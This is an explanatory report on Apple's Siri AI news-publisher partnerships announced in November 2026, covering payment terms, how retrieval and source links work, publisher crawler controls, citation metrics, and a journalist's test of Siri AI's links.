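# Source links and accuracy claims in Siri AI's news answers

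## Siri AI and Apple's announcement of 30 November 2026

Siri AI, which Apple introduced on 8 June 2026, is a rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reports that people running test versions of Apple's software had it first, in English, and that the wider release came on 14 September with iOS 27, the year's new iPhone operating system. Apple still labels Siri AI a beta. In its June announcement, Apple describes an assistant that can answer questions from the web, find things in the user's messages, emails and photos, and take account of what is on the screen. Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for the AI features in its operating systems, which also include image tools and notification summaries. Its models build on Google's technology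 under a multiyear deal the two companies confirmed in January, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Apple announced commercial agreements that let Siri AI use the work of news organisations in its answers. A news organisation with such an agreement is a partner publisher. Apple also said that day that Siri AI's answers link to their sources and that the agreements make the answers more timely and accurate. These two claims need separate evidence, because an answer can be right or wrong whether or not it includes links.

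### What Apple said

Apple's central claim is that Siri AI's "broad world knowledge responses" will use "past and real-time reporting" from selected publications. These responses are answers about the world in general, such as what a court decided yesterday. The agreements do not affect answers Siri AI draws from the user's own data, such as when a friend's flight lands. "Past" reporting means publishers' archives, and "real-time" reporting means stories as they come out. Apple does not say how far back the archives go or how long a new story takes to reach Siri AI. The delay matters because publishers correct and update stories within hours, and an assistant that works from the first version will repeat what the publisher has since withdrawn.

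Apple names 21 organisations as first partners and ends the list with "and many more". Welch (2026) is therefore right to report "at least 21" partners in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push*.

| Based in | Partners Apple names |
|---|---|
| United States | Associated Press, CNN, Axios, Newsmax, The Washington Post, Los Angeles Times, USA Today Co., The Atlantic, Sports Illustrated, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc. |
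| United Kingdom | BBC, The Guardian, The Telegraph |
| Canada | Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia |
| Australia | Australian Broadcasting Corporation |
| New Zealand | RNZ (Radio New Zealand) |
| South Korea | The Chosun Daily |

Some of these partners are single titles and others are groups. For USA Today Co., Apple mentions the national paper and gives four local papers as examples: The Detroit News, The Tennessean, The Arizona Republic and The Indianapolis Star. Apple names no titles for Hearst, which publishes both daily newspapers and magazines, so readers cannot tell which of them Siri AI may use. Apple also gives no criterion for choosing its partners. The list is incomplete, so a publisher missing from it may still have an agreement.

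Apple writes that the partnerships expand Siri AI's ability to provide "accurate, up-to-date information from the web", and that a broad set of current news sources helps to make answers "even more timely and accurate". The second claim implies that the answers were already timely and accurate, but Apple supplies no measurements from before or after the agreements.

The claim is easy to believe for timeliness, because an assistant that can draw on this morning's reports can answer questions about this morning. Voorhees, in *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, recalls noticeable gaps in Siri's knowledge of current events when he tested Apple's new Mac software over the summer, and he expects the partnerships to help fill them. He was responding to the announcement and describes no new test. Access alone does not ensure accuracy, because a system can garble a report it has access to, as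 Apple's notification summaries did with news alerts in 2024 and 2025.

Apple says that "responses include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", so that users can tap through and read more on the publisher's own platform. News coverage attributed this claim to Apple, and CNA's *Apple taps news publishers to power responses from Siri AI* (2026) put it in the summary line. Taken literally, the claim describes where an answer came from. Apple does not promise a link for every story in an answer, and it does not say that the linked page will support a given sentence.

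Apple's last claim is that it intends to sign more global and regional publishers for "locally relevant" news as Siri AI reaches more of the world. The table suggests that it needs them, because Siri AI works in English, Korean, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, yet none of the 21 named organisations is based in a country where one of the last four is the main language. Some of the larger partners publish in several languages, but Apple does not say whether the agreements cover those editions.

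### What was new

The partnerships were new, but Apple had advertised answers from the web in June, and Siri AI was answering news questions well before any partner's name was public.

The links also seem to predate the partnerships, though the evidence is indirect. Apple describes the links in the present tense, in a passage on what Siri AI does in general, but says the partners' reporting "will be" part of answers. Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, tried the assistant on the day of the announcement and received links to outlets that are not on Apple's list. Source links therefore do not seem to depend on an agreement with the publisher. Apple does not say when it introduced them.

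It is also unclear when partners' reporting began to appear in answers. Apple used the future tense in its announcement, which suggests a gradual start. But the Associated Press, the American news agency, wrote at the top of its own announcement that day that its news "is now available" through Siri AI. Both can be true if publishers join one at a time. In that case, a test from 30 November may have included some partners' material and missed the rest.

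Apple released no new software with the announcement. The news feature requires version 27.2 of Apple's operating systems, which had been out for five weeks. *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (Washenko, 2026) reported that version's release for all of Apple's platforms on 26 October. Anyone with a suitable, up-to-date device already had what the feature needs.

### Who can use it

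Siri AI works in six languages on devices that support Apple Intelligence. English came first, and version 27.2 added the other five. Apple says some features may be missing in some regions or languages, but does not say whether partner news is one of them. Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI.

In the European Union, Siri AI is available on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Apple, which is only one party to the dispute, says regulators accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". Nothing had changed for these users by late October, according to the headline of AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages*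 (2026). In the November release, Apple says only that it is working with the EU to find a way forward.

Apple also sets daily limits on features that run on its servers, including Siri AI. The limits vary with the complexity of the request and the load on the system, and Apple gives no numbers. It says it will charge for expanded access in future. In September, 9to5Mac reported that most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, would include more access. Few people who ask about the headlines once a day are likely to notice the limits, but a researcher checking Siri AI's answers to several hundred news questions may well reach them.

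### How Apple pays publishers

Apple has not published the terms. The public details come from two news reports that rely on unnamed people, one published before the announcement and one after it.

The Wall Street Journal published the earlier report on 12 August. According to its main passage, which Mendes quotes in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, Apple had proposed a "variable compensation plan" that pays publishers when Siri AI uses their content, and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget", or at least $100 million. The agreements would run for several years. Neither Mendes nor MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content*, which also covers the report, says whether the budget was for one year or the whole term.

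Payment by use is unusual. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI* contrasts it with the guaranteed fees that OpenAI and most other large AI companies have typically offered publishers for broad access. With a guaranteed fee, the AI company pays the same whether or not anyone asks about the news, while payment by use leaves the publisher with the risk that few people will ask. Some publishers had reason to be wary of Apple's terms. According to MacRumors, several left Apple News+, the subscription service Apple started in 2019, because they were unhappy with the results of their agreements.

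The later report came with the announcement. According to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI*, two people familiar with the agreements said that Apple pays publishers by how much of their content it uses, out of a pool of money that it has set aside. This fits the August account and adds the pool, which could make a real difference to what a publisher earns. If Apple paid a fixed price per use, a publisher's income would depend on its own uses alone. If Apple instead divides a fixed pool in proportion to use, the income also depends on everyone else's:

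payment to a publisher = pool × (that publisher's uses ÷ all partners' uses)

Suppose the pool is $100 million and one newspaper accounts for 2 per cent of all uses, so it receives $2 million. If Apple then signs enough new partners to double the total number of uses, while the newspaper's own number stays the same, its share falls to 1 per cent and its payment to $1 million. Apple's plan to add publishers would in that case reduce payments to existing ones, unless the pool also grew. It is not public whether the pool is fixed or whether Apple divides it in strict proportion to uses.

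Associated Press, one of the partners, explains why it signed in *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026). Its chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, says that technology companies rely on the agency because "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". She also calls it crucial that such companies work with the news industry on commercial models that protect intellectual property and pay fairly. Heitmann represents a seller of news, and she does not claim that Siri AI's answers are accurate or that AP has checked any. Voorhees, who writes for a small publication, worries that the agreements go only to the largest publishers and may draw still more readers away from the open web, though he welcomes the improvement as a user.

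### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither Apple nor AP gives a sum. The nine-figure budget is the only number in these reports, and it dates from when Apple was still negotiating.

Apple has not said what counts as a use. Siri AI might retrieve an article and discard it, pass the text to the language model, base a sentence on it, or show a link to it, which the user might then open. Any of these events could be the unit of payment, and the choice would change the bill. An answer that draws on five articles and links to two of them contains five uses if every article it draws on counts, but two if only the linked articles count.

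The choice matters most when an answer rests on a partner's reporting but shows no link to it. The publisher then gains no reader, and it earns money only if Apple pays for uses without a visible link. Spoken answers raise the same difficulty. MacRumors lists the new HomePod mini among the devices with Siri AI, and that speaker has no screen to show a link. Whatever the unit is, payment by use requires Apple to keep some record of which publishers' material went into its answers. Comparing that record with the links users saw could show how often the two agree, but Apple has announced no plan to publish one.

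It is also unclear whether the partnerships include training rights, which would let Apple use articles to adjust the model itself, not just look them up when a question comes in. Mendes and MacRumors both note, citing the Journal's report, that some of Apple's earlier agreements with publishers included these rights. In November Apple wrote that the partnerships let Siri AI "reference" news sources, which suggests looking articles up but does not rule out training. AP's statement does not mention training.

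The announcement contains no accuracy figures, such as an error rate for news answers or a comparison with Siri AI before the partnerships. It also gives no count of how many answers carry a link. Apple declined to comment to the Journal in August and did not respond to Scire's request on 30 November.

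## How Siri AI turns published reporting into an answer

To answer a news question, Siri AI searches for relevant documents and gives text from them to a language model, which writes a new answer. Finding the documents and passing their text to the model is called retrieval. Retrieval lets a model answer questions about events after its training ended, but the answer depends on which pages the search returns and how the model uses them.

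Apple has named the main parts of this system and described in general terms what they do, but it has not published how they handle a news question from start to finish. Press reports supply a few of the missing details. For the rest, the best guide is how similar systems usually work.

### An invented example

Suppose a fire breaks out overnight in a warehouse in Eastmoor, a made-up town. Police first count 12 dead. By the afternoon they have lowered the count to nine, because three people on the first list turn out to be alive in hospital. Four texts could affect Siri AI's answer:

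| Published | Text | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Eastmoor Herald, on an earlier warehouse fire | 4 |
| Today, 8 a.m. | Eastmoor Herald, first version of its story | 12 |
| Today, 9 a.m. | A national news site, which never updates its story | 12 |
| Today, 2 p.m. | Eastmoor Herald, new version at the same web address | 9, with three people in critical condition |

At 3 p.m. someone asks Siri AI how many people died in the Eastmoor warehouse fire. A good answer would be that nine people died, according to police, who had earlier put the number at 12. It would link to the Herald's story.

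### From the question to a search

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, described the first steps at a June press briefing transcribed in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Models on the device turn speech into text. A program called the system orchestrator then coordinates the request, and can draw on the user's apps, personal content and screen. For questions about current events, Federighi said, responses are "grounded" through Apple's World Knowledge Service, meaning the model bases its answer on material from the service. Siri AI can also use the service for requests unrelated to news, such as suggesting drinks for a shared lunch in a demonstration that Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* describes.

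This resembles World Knowledge Answers, a design that Bloomberg reported in September 2025. According to Note's *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026*, the new Siri would have a planner, a search system and a summarizer. Apple has not confirmed that the finished product has these parts.

The search system may receive different words from the ones the user spoke. Apple says in its *Search & Privacy* notice, dated 26 October 2026, that when Siri needs the web, "your request or a subset of it" may go to Apple. Assistants commonly have a language model rewrite the question as one or more search queries. They need to do so for follow-up questions, because a search for "How many are in hospital?" is useless unless it also mentions the town and the fire. Apple has not described how Siri AI turns a question into search queries.

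A poor query can lead to the wrong document. If the Eastmoor question becomes "Eastmoor warehouse fire deaths", with nothing to show the fire is recent, the 2019 story also matches. Siri AI might then answer that four people died. The system could also fail to search at all. A model that relies only on its training has no information about last night's fire, so its answer can only state that or give a made-up number.

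### The models and where they run

The orchestrator also decides where the language model runs. Simpler requests can stay on the device, and harder ones go to a server. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said at the briefing that the goal is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. The choice is among Apple's third generation of Foundation Models, a family of five that Apple described in June:

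| Model | Runs on | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The device | General tasks; 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer, more powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation; 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
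| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning, tasks that require the model to use other software |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and more of them generally allow a model to do more.

Apple has not said which model writes news answers. AFM 3 Cloud and Cloud Pro are the most likely candidates because Apple lists Siri AI among the features that rely on server-side models, but the list covers Siri AI as a whole, not news answers specifically. A user could find out whether a server handled a news question by turning on the device setting that logs requests to Apple's servers, asking the question, and exporting the log. Apple explains how to turn on and export the log but does not say that it includes the model's name.

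All three server models run on Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024 to process requests too demanding for a phone. Apple says it uses personal data there only to fulfil the request, does not keep the data, and has no access to it. It also lets outside researchers inspect the software to check these promises.

Apple's privacy promises cover the model's work but not the web search. Apple says in its search notice that it may store the request Siri sends to the web but does not link it to the user's Apple Account. If someone gets a wrong casualty count, Apple may have a record of the search but probably has no copy of the answer, unless the user has agreed to share more. To protect privacy, Apple has made it harder for itself to look for mistakes, which a company that keeps its users' conversations can do by reviewing them.

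### Google's part

Apple describes the five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Many press accounts go further and say Siri AI is based on Gemini, Google's family of models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, writes that Siri AI "runs on Google Gemini models". The deal the companies announced in January encouraged this reading. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes the deal as an agreement to use Gemini as the basis of Apple's models, and cites a Bloomberg report that Apple will pay $1 billion a year.

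Much of the disagreement is about what "based on Gemini" means. Apple denies one reading, that Siri AI is Google's assistant under another name. Federighi said Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, none of the Gemini app's code, and no Google Search "as the foundation of our system".

Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it used "the technologies behind" Gemini to build its models. Subramanya was more specific about the four models other than Cloud Pro. He said Apple had "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to a MacRumors account quoted in MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Engineers call this distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The result is a separate model that has its own parameters and doesn't need Gemini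 to answer a user's question.

Cloud Pro's connection to Gemini is less clear. Subramanya said only that its quality was "similar to" that of Gemini's best models. The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* mentions reports that the heaviest reasoning behind Siri relies on a large custom model from Google. Apple says all its new models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but not whether that foundation came from Gemini. It is therefore fair to call them Apple models built with Gemini technology, but it is not public whether any of them started as a copy of a Gemini model.

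Google also provides the data centres for Cloud Pro. InfoQ (2026) calls this "an expansion, not a migration", since Apple's own servers still run alongside them. Apple says it keeps complete control of the Private Cloud Compute software in both places. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* reports that a permission prompt tells users when a feature sends data to Google's cloud.

Google does not appear to choose the sources for Siri AI's news answers. Siri AI and Google's Gemini assistant use different models and search systems, so a test of one is weak evidence of how often the other gets the news wrong.

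### Applebot and Apple's search index

A search engine searches an index because it cannot read the whole web for each question. The index is an organised store of pages that a program called a crawler has fetched in advance. Apple's crawler is Applebot. A developer noticed it in November 2014, according to PPC Land, and Apple confirmed in May 2015 that the crawler was its own.

Apple says on its help page for website owners that pages Applebot has fetched may give AI models "additional context and up-to-date content", for instance when Siri answers world knowledge questions. That is the clearest documented path from a newspaper's website to a Siri AI answer, though there may be others. Near Media's *Siri AI, Z-Click 68%, Gemini + GBP, AI Liability, Siri Search* describes Siri's world knowledge as a web index plus a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts about people, places and things.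 A knowledge graph is a better source for stable facts, such as the height of a mountain, than for numbers that changed earlier the same day.

Apple lists some of the factors that may decide which pages come first in its search results:

- how users have engaged with the results
- how well the page matches the search terms
- how many other pages link to it, and how good those pages are
- the user's approximate location
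- the design of the page

The list includes neither time of publication nor accuracy. It may be incomplete, and a search system that handles news presumably considers dates. But links and visits take time to build up, so by themselves they would favour the Eastmoor story published at 8 a.m. over one published at 2 p.m.

Even when the search picks the right page, it may use an old copy. Apple says it caches pages, or keeps copies of them, so that Applebot can fetch them less often. It does not say how long it keeps the copy of a news story. If Applebot read the Herald's story at 8:15 and has not fetched it again, Siri AI will answer at 3 p.m. that 12 people died. This is the stale document error, and it can look odd to the user because the linked page now gives the number as nine.

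The Herald can do little about it. Google's Search Console lets website owners ask Google to visit a page again. PPC Land notes that Apple has no equivalent and no way to submit a web address. Applebot also covers less of the web. In Cloudflare figures that PPC Land cites, Google's crawler reached almost 15 times as many different pages as Applebot over two months, so a small local paper's story is more likely to be missing from Apple's index than from Google's.

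### How publishers can limit Apple's use of their pages

Publishers can let Apple list their pages in search while refusing other uses. They do this through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and through tags in the pages themselves. The main options have different effects:

| What the publisher does | Apple's search results | Text for AI-written answers | Training Apple's models |
|---|---|---|---|
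| Blocks Applebot | No | No | No |
| Blocks Applebot-Extended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds the "nosnippet" tag | Title only | No | Yes |
| Marks the page as paywalled | Yes | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the setting lets Apple use the page in that way. The table covers only what Applebot collects, and Apple might still receive the same text under a commercial agreement.

A publisher that wants to stay in search but out of training can block Applebot-Extended. This is a label in robots.txt, not a second crawler, and it specifies how Apple may use what Applebot has already fetched. Search Engine Roundtable's *Site Rules For Applebot-Extended Are Not Considered In Ranking For Search* (2026) reports that Apple added a line to its help page in September saying that blocking Applebot-Extended does not affect a site's search ranking.

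Siri AI's answers can still use a publisher's work after the publisher refuses to let Apple train on it. To prevent this, the publisher needs the "nosnippet" tag, which also makes Apple's search results show the page's title without a description. If a publisher has no tag, paywall or agreement with Apple, its reporting may appear in Siri AI's answers without the publisher being paid. That would explain why Siri AI links to outlets that are not among Apple's named partners.

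If a site gives instructions to Google's crawler but does not mention Applebot, Applebot follows the instructions for Google. PPC Land explains that this does not extend to training, so a site that has never named Applebot-Extended has allowed training by default. In 2024 the journalist Ben Welsh checked 1,167 mostly English-language news sites and found that 294, about a quarter, blocked Applebot-Extended, while 53 per cent blocked OpenAI's crawler.

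PPC Land reported that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, planned to block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, starting on 15 September 2026, for sites that newly join its service. Cloudflare counts Applebot as a training crawler because Apple uses it for both search and training. A new local news site could therefore disappear from Apple's search without its editors deciding to leave.

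### What a commercial agreement could add

An agreement could give Siri AI material that Applebot cannot supply, most obviously text behind a paywall. Apple says Applebot does not crawl sites that require a login or have a paywall. Some publishers let crawlers read articles that human readers must pay for, but Apple will not use the text in AI-written answers if the publisher marks those pages as paywalled. Several partners, including The Washington Post and The Atlantic, sell subscriptions, but Apple has not said whether Siri AI may use their subscriber-only articles.

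Archives are another possibility, which Apple partly confirmed in November when it promised "past" reporting. But many old stories are already on the open web, and Apple does not say whether partners are adding others. A larger archive also contains more old stories that Siri AI could mistake for today's. If the Herald's 2019 report had been missing from Apple's index, Siri AI could not have confused the two fires.

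Speed would matter most in the Eastmoor case. A publisher can send its stories directly to another company through a feed, without waiting for a crawler. A good feed also carries corrections, so at 2 p.m. the Herald's system would send Apple's a notice that the new version replaces the old one. Apple's promise of "real-time" reporting may mean that it uses feeds, but Apple has not confirmed that. It also has not said what happens to an answer when a publisher corrects or withdraws the story behind it.

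The agreements may also give publishers information, since Apple says in its search notice that it may share aggregated data with them about the websites it used for search responses. Apple may therefore already have the kind of record needed to pay publishers by use.

Each of these additions would improve what the search can find. None would stop the model from misreading a story once it has it.

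### Selecting passages and writing the answer

Apple has documented almost nothing about how Siri AI turns a list of pages into a paragraph. Systems of this kind usually split each page into passages, score the passages for relevance to the question, and give the highest-scoring ones to the model along with the question. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called its context window, and longer inputs cost more and take more time.

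Splitting a story into passages can separate a fact from its correction. The Herald's afternoon version mentions both numbers because it explains that police revised their count. A passage that includes "12 people" but ends before the explanation would lead either a person or a machine to the wrong count.

The model can also combine conflicting reports into a false statement. Suppose it receives the national site's report that 12 people died and the Herald's report that three people are in critical condition. It might write that 12 people died and three are in critical condition. Both figures come from real news stories, but the sentence is false because it counts the same three people as both dead and alive. Preferring the newest page would help here, but it wouldn't always work, because a site that rewrites the morning's news at 2:30 p.m. can publish the old number with a new timestamp.

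Even with a single, current source, the model can alter a claim. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and the source passages make some continuations much more likely than others but don't force it to copy. "Three people are in critical condition" can become "three more people have died". Smaller changes can also mislead. If the police said "at least nine" and the answer says "nine", it presents a provisional count as final. Short answers increase this risk because qualifications and attributions are the easiest words to cut.

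Researchers call an answer faithful if it says only what its sources say, whether or not the sources are right. If Siri AI retrieves the old copy of the Herald's story and reports 12 deaths, its answer is faithful but wrong. If it misreports that copy's figure as nine, the answer is unfaithful, even though nine happens to be correct. Someone checking Siri AI's news answers therefore has to compare them both with the pages it used and with the best information available at the time. Checking an answer against a page is difficult when the page has changed since Apple copied it.

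Apple says it has improved AFM 3 Cloud's ability to "accurately recall information within its context window". A faithful news answer requires this ability, but Apple gives no separate figure for it, and its published evaluations of the models have no separate results for news.

### Attaching the links

Apple's help page for website owners gives firmer evidence that the links predate the partnerships. Apple updated the page on the day it introduced Siri AI, according to Search Engine Journal, and the new text mentioned answers that "may include links" to their source pages. Apple's November announcement described the links without the word "may".

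Apple has not explained how Siri AI decides which link to attach to which statement. Some assistants have the model insert a reference as it writes each sentence. Others finish the answer first and then look for a page that matches each statement. An assistant can also list the pages it retrieved without matching them to statements, which leaves the reader to work out which page supports which statement.

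Matching can fail even when the answer is correct. Siri AI might tell the user that nine people died but link to the national site, whose story about the same fire has nearly the same wording but still reports 12 deaths. A user who opened the link would conclude that Siri AI had got the number wrong. A link can also be too general to confirm the answer. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) describes a question about Boston that led to the homepages of local newsrooms. The Herald's homepage might carry the fire story at 3 p.m. and a different story by the evening.

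## What a source link shows, and where Siri AI's links led

A source link appears with an answer and leads to a page the assistant says it used. How much a reader can check depends on where the link goes. The table lists four ways to credit a source, from least to most useful for checking. Its example is an invented fire, the Eastmoor fire, after which police lowered the death count from 12 to nine.

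| What the answer gives | Eastmoor example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's name | "According to the Eastmoor Herald" | Decide how far to trust the publisher, then search for the story |
| A link to a homepage | The Herald's front page | Look for the story, if it is still there |
| A link to an article | The national site's story about the fire | Read about the fire, and perhaps find a different number |
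| A supporting link | The Herald's 2 p.m. version | Confirm that the Herald reports nine deaths |

Attribution means telling the reader which publisher a statement comes from. The name alone helps readers judge the publisher's reliability if they already know it. But the assistant may name the wrong publisher, and the reader has to find the story to discover that.

A homepage link leads to the right news site. As GeekRadar points out, the reader then has to find the headline that matches a particular sentence in the answer, and the story may no longer be on the page.

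An article link spares the reader that search, but an article on the right subject may still not contain the statement. A supporting link is a source link whose page backs the statement it accompanies. The same page can support one sentence and contradict the next. For example, the national site's story supports "the fire broke out overnight" but contradicts "nine people died".

A page can also stop supporting a statement. GeekRadar gives the example of a news agency story that a newspaper publishes in the morning and the agency revises later that day. The two versions may have the same byline but differ on an important number. The reader then needs the publication time and the update note to work out what was known when. Siri AI now draws on the Associated Press, whose stories many newspapers republish, so its users may well encounter this problem.

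A link can also support a statement without leading to the organisation that did the reporting, because news outlets republish reports from elsewhere. India's Deccan Chronicle, for example, carried Reuters' report on Apple's announcement, so a link to that copy would take the reader to the newspaper's site rather than to Reuters.

Even a supporting link does not make a statement true, since the linked page may itself be wrong.

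### Citation recall, citation precision and link coverage

Researchers commonly use two measures of how well links support an answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang introduced them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), a study in which people checked the answers of four AI search engines sentence by sentence.

citation recall = statements fully supported by their links ÷ all statements

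citation precision = links that support their statement ÷ all links

The count of statements leaves out sentences with no claim about the outside world, such as an offer of further help. Suppose Siri AI makes four statements about the Eastmoor fire:

| Statement | Links shown with it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine people died | Herald, 2 p.m. version | Yes |
| Three people are in critical condition | National site | No, its story does not mention them |
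| The fire broke out overnight | Herald and national site | Yes, by both |
| The mayor has ordered an inquiry | None | No |

Links fully support two of the four statements, so citation recall is 50 per cent. Three of the four links support the statement they accompany, so citation precision is 75 per cent.

An assistant can raise its precision or its recall at the expense of the other. If Siri AI linked only the first statement, its precision would be 100 per cent and its recall 25 per cent. If it attached both pages to all four statements, the Herald's story would support three of them, raising recall to 75 per cent. But only four of the eight links would support their statement, so precision would fall to 50 per cent. A company that publishes only one of these figures therefore gives an incomplete result.

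Both measures also depend on someone's judgement of what counts as support. Thakur and colleagues, in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), used versions of the two measures that give partial credit when a page supports part of a statement. They compared human judges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a scale of full, partial and no support. When the human judges worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same level in 56 per cent of cases.

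Link coverage is a simpler measure, the share of stories or statements in an answer that have at least one supporting link. Counted by story, the Eastmoor answer has full coverage, because it is about one story and has a link that supports part of it. Counting by story hides the missing support for two of the statements, but it suits a roundup of the day's news, where a reader first needs one good page for each story.

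To measure citation recall and precision, a tester must know which link belongs to which statement. If an assistant shows one list of sources for the whole answer, the tester has to compare every statement with every page on the list. This scoring is more lenient because any page on the list can count as support, and it doesn't measure the work a reader must do to find the right page.

### How Siri AI displays its sources

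On an iPhone, Siri AI's answer first appears at the top of the screen, around the cutout Apple calls the Dynamic Island. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) explains that users can swipe on the answer to see more information and ask follow-up questions. *Siri AI Hands On* describes short replies, often a single paragraph, with key words in bold and more detail after a swipe. Anyone counting links therefore needs to record whether they counted those in the short answer or the expanded one.

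A separate Siri app stores whole conversations. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, published when the public test version of iOS 27 came out, mentions a "Sources" popup in the app. The app therefore seems to list sources for the answer as a whole, though it may also put links beside individual sentences. Some of the popups were empty. The column's illustrated example involved the user's emails, not news, and Apple may have fixed the fault since.

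Mac users also saw links before the publisher agreements. A tester for MacPaw, which makes Mac software, asked Siri AI several factual questions and received detailed answers "with links to sources and images where appropriate". This test is more direct evidence than Apple's wording that the links predate the agreements.

Apple has written little about how Siri AI displays source links. In June, it announced answers from the web but did not mention source links. In November, it promised the links but did not explain where they appear or how a user can match one to a sentence in the answer.

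Spoken answers may still include links, because *Siri AI Hands On* found that an iPhone that answers aloud also displays text. According to Apple's *Turn on and activate Siri on iPhone*, Siri answers aloud when the user activates it by voice, or with a button if the phone is not in silent mode. Users can change these settings.

The links are of no immediate use when the user cannot look at a screen. Siri AI also works through AirPods and in CarPlay, Apple's system for car displays. Apple promotes Siri in CarPlay as a way to stay informed "without taking your hands off the wheel", and a driver should not be tapping through to a news story. A driver can learn the source only if Siri reads the publisher's name aloud as part of the answer. In its November announcement, Apple promised links but not spoken publisher names.

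The Siri app syncs conversations across a user's devices, so someone who hears an answer in the car might be able to find it later on a Mac and check it. Apple does not say in either announcement whether a saved conversation keeps its links.

Typing a spoken news question again is a poor way to check the answer, because the typed question may get a different answer with different sources. When MacStories asked for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, the spoken request got the right answer, but the typed one brought up a two-year-old EP.

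### Nieman Lab's test of 30 November

Scire is deputy editor of Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about the future of journalism. On the day of Apple's announcement, Scire asked Siri AI for Monday's news, the weekend's news and the news around Boston. Scire thought the assistant "answered reasonably well", but its links were much less satisfactory.

| Question | Main stories Siri AI named | Where its links led |
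|---|---|---|
| News around Boston | Not reported | The homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |
| The day's top news | The end of the hurricane season; Amazon's re:Invent conference; a breakdown in Israeli talks on a unity government; a White House statement on Nvidia export controls; reports that Kim Jong Un will visit China | A USA Today Co. article on Yahoo News; a roundup from DailyAI |
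| The weekend's news | The seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to US data centres; Spain's political shift to the right | The Profiler, a South African news site, on South Africa's presidency of a UN conference; a press release about supply chains |

The homepages in the Boston links may really have been Siri AI's sources. A front page carries many headlines and short summaries, and Siri AI could write a list of local news from those alone. But the answer would then be based on headlines and summaries instead of full reports, and the evidence for it would disappear as soon as editors changed the page.

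The web addresses of the two pages linked for the day's news give some idea of what they cover. The Yahoo page appears to be a running file of Florida news over the holiday and may well mention the end of the hurricane season. The DailyAI page is a briefing that leads with a copyright dispute between OpenAI and India and has four more items, which could include Amazon's conference or Nvidia's exports. Neither page seems likely to cover Israel's coalition talks or Kim's travel plans.

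The most serious gap was in the weekend answer, which gave no link for any of the three stories Siri AI put first. Both linked pages also appear to date from Monday, although the question was about the weekend.

The Profiler link's answer had a relevance problem, but the link shows that Siri AI can find very recent pages. The page's address includes the time 6 p.m. in South Africa, or 11 a.m. in Boston, and Scire published the results at 2:36 that afternoon. If the page went online at the time in its address, it reached Siri AI's answers within about three and a half hours, even though its publisher was not on Apple's list.

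Siri AI may have linked to roundups and live pages, where a reader might expect the original reports, because it turns "What's the news today?" into a search for nearly the same words. Yahoo's page offers "news updates", DailyAI's is a "briefing" and The Profiler's is headed "in the news today". Pages like these would match such a search better than a report on a bank seizure, which need not contain the word "news". This is a guess based on three answers, since Apple has not published the queries Siri AI sends.

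### Counting the links

The three answers contained seven links, three to homepages and four to specific pages. None opened on the site of a partner Apple had named. The USA Today Co. article came from a partner but opened on Yahoo News.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Siri AI rarely links to partners. Suppose that, over many answers, 35 per cent of its links go to partners' sites, and treat each link as an independent draw. The chance that seven links in a row all go elsewhere is then

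0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05, or about one in 20.

With a true share of 20 per cent, the chance is about one in five. So even on this simple calculation, the result is compatible with partners receiving a quarter of all links. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the links were not independent. The three Boston homepages came from one answer, and whatever led Siri AI to link to the first probably led it to link to the others.

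Link coverage counts the stories that have support, and one page can support several stories or none, so two links for five stories doesn't necessarily mean the day's answer had 40 per cent coverage. If neither page supports what Siri AI wrote, coverage is zero. If the Yahoo page covers the hurricane season and DailyAI's covers both Amazon and Nvidia, coverage is three out of five, or 60 per cent. If one page summarises all five stories, it is 100 per cent. To find the true figure, someone would have to open both pages and look for each story. Scire does not report which stories the two pages covered.

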